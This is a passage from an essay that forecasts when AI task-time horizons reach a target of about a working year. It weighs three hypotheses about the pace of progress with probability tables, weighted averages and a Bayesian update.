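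The pace is uncertain, so the calculation gives the initial doubling time a lognormal distribution, with a median of four months and a two-thirds chance of lying between 2.7 and 6 months. If the trend continues, the doubling time stays constant. If progress speeds up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so progress is about 2.2 times as fast by the time the horizon reaches the target. If progress levels off, the horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200, 1,000 or 5,000 hours, each equally likely.

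| Hypothesis | Median date | Reached by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | July 2028 | 26% | 66% | 96% |
| Progress speeds up | November 2027 | 55% | 88% | 99% |
| Progress levels off | none | 6% | 19% | 31% |

Levelling off would mainly make the horizon less likely to reach the target, rather than delay it. With a ceiling of 5,000 hours, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours only about three months later than on the old trend. With either of the lower ceilings, it never reaches 2,000 unless someone finds a new method.

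To combine the hypotheses, multiply each probability by the weight of its hypothesis and add the results. With weights of 50% for continuation, 20% for speeding up and 30% for levelling off, the chance of reaching the target by the end of 2028 is

0.5 × 66% + 0.2 × 88% + 0.3 × 19% = 56%

| Weights: continues / speeds up / levels off | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Never without a new method | Median date |
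|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 26% | 56% | 77% | 20% | September 2028 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 37% | 68% | 85% | 13% | May 2028 |
| 30 / 10 / 60 | 17% | 40% | 57% | 40% | September 2029 |

The weights are illustrative, and there is no established way to choose them. The frequency of large jumps that AI Impacts found is little help, because it comes from a biased sample of mostly slow-moving metrics. Published forecasts answer slightly different questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8%. They also cite Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

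Replacing the most optimistic weights about speed with the most pessimistic ones shifts the median by 16 months but triples the chance that the target stays out of reach. Two forecasters could therefore give median dates little more than a year apart while disagreeing strongly about whether current methods will reach the target at all.

The choice of target can matter more than the weights. If real work is 33 times harder for AI than benchmark tasks, as Naam estimates for OpenAI, the target moves another five doublings away. Under simple continuation, that delays the median from July 2028 to spring 2030. A ceiling would also matter more, because 5,000 hours on the benchmark would correspond to only about 150 hours of real work.

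A forecaster would learn little by waiting to see whether the horizon reaches a working year by the end of 2027. Suppose it doesn't, and the forecaster started with the 50/20/30 weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance of that outcome under its hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Continuation stays at 50%, speeding up falls from 20% to 12%, and levelling off rises from 30% to 38%.
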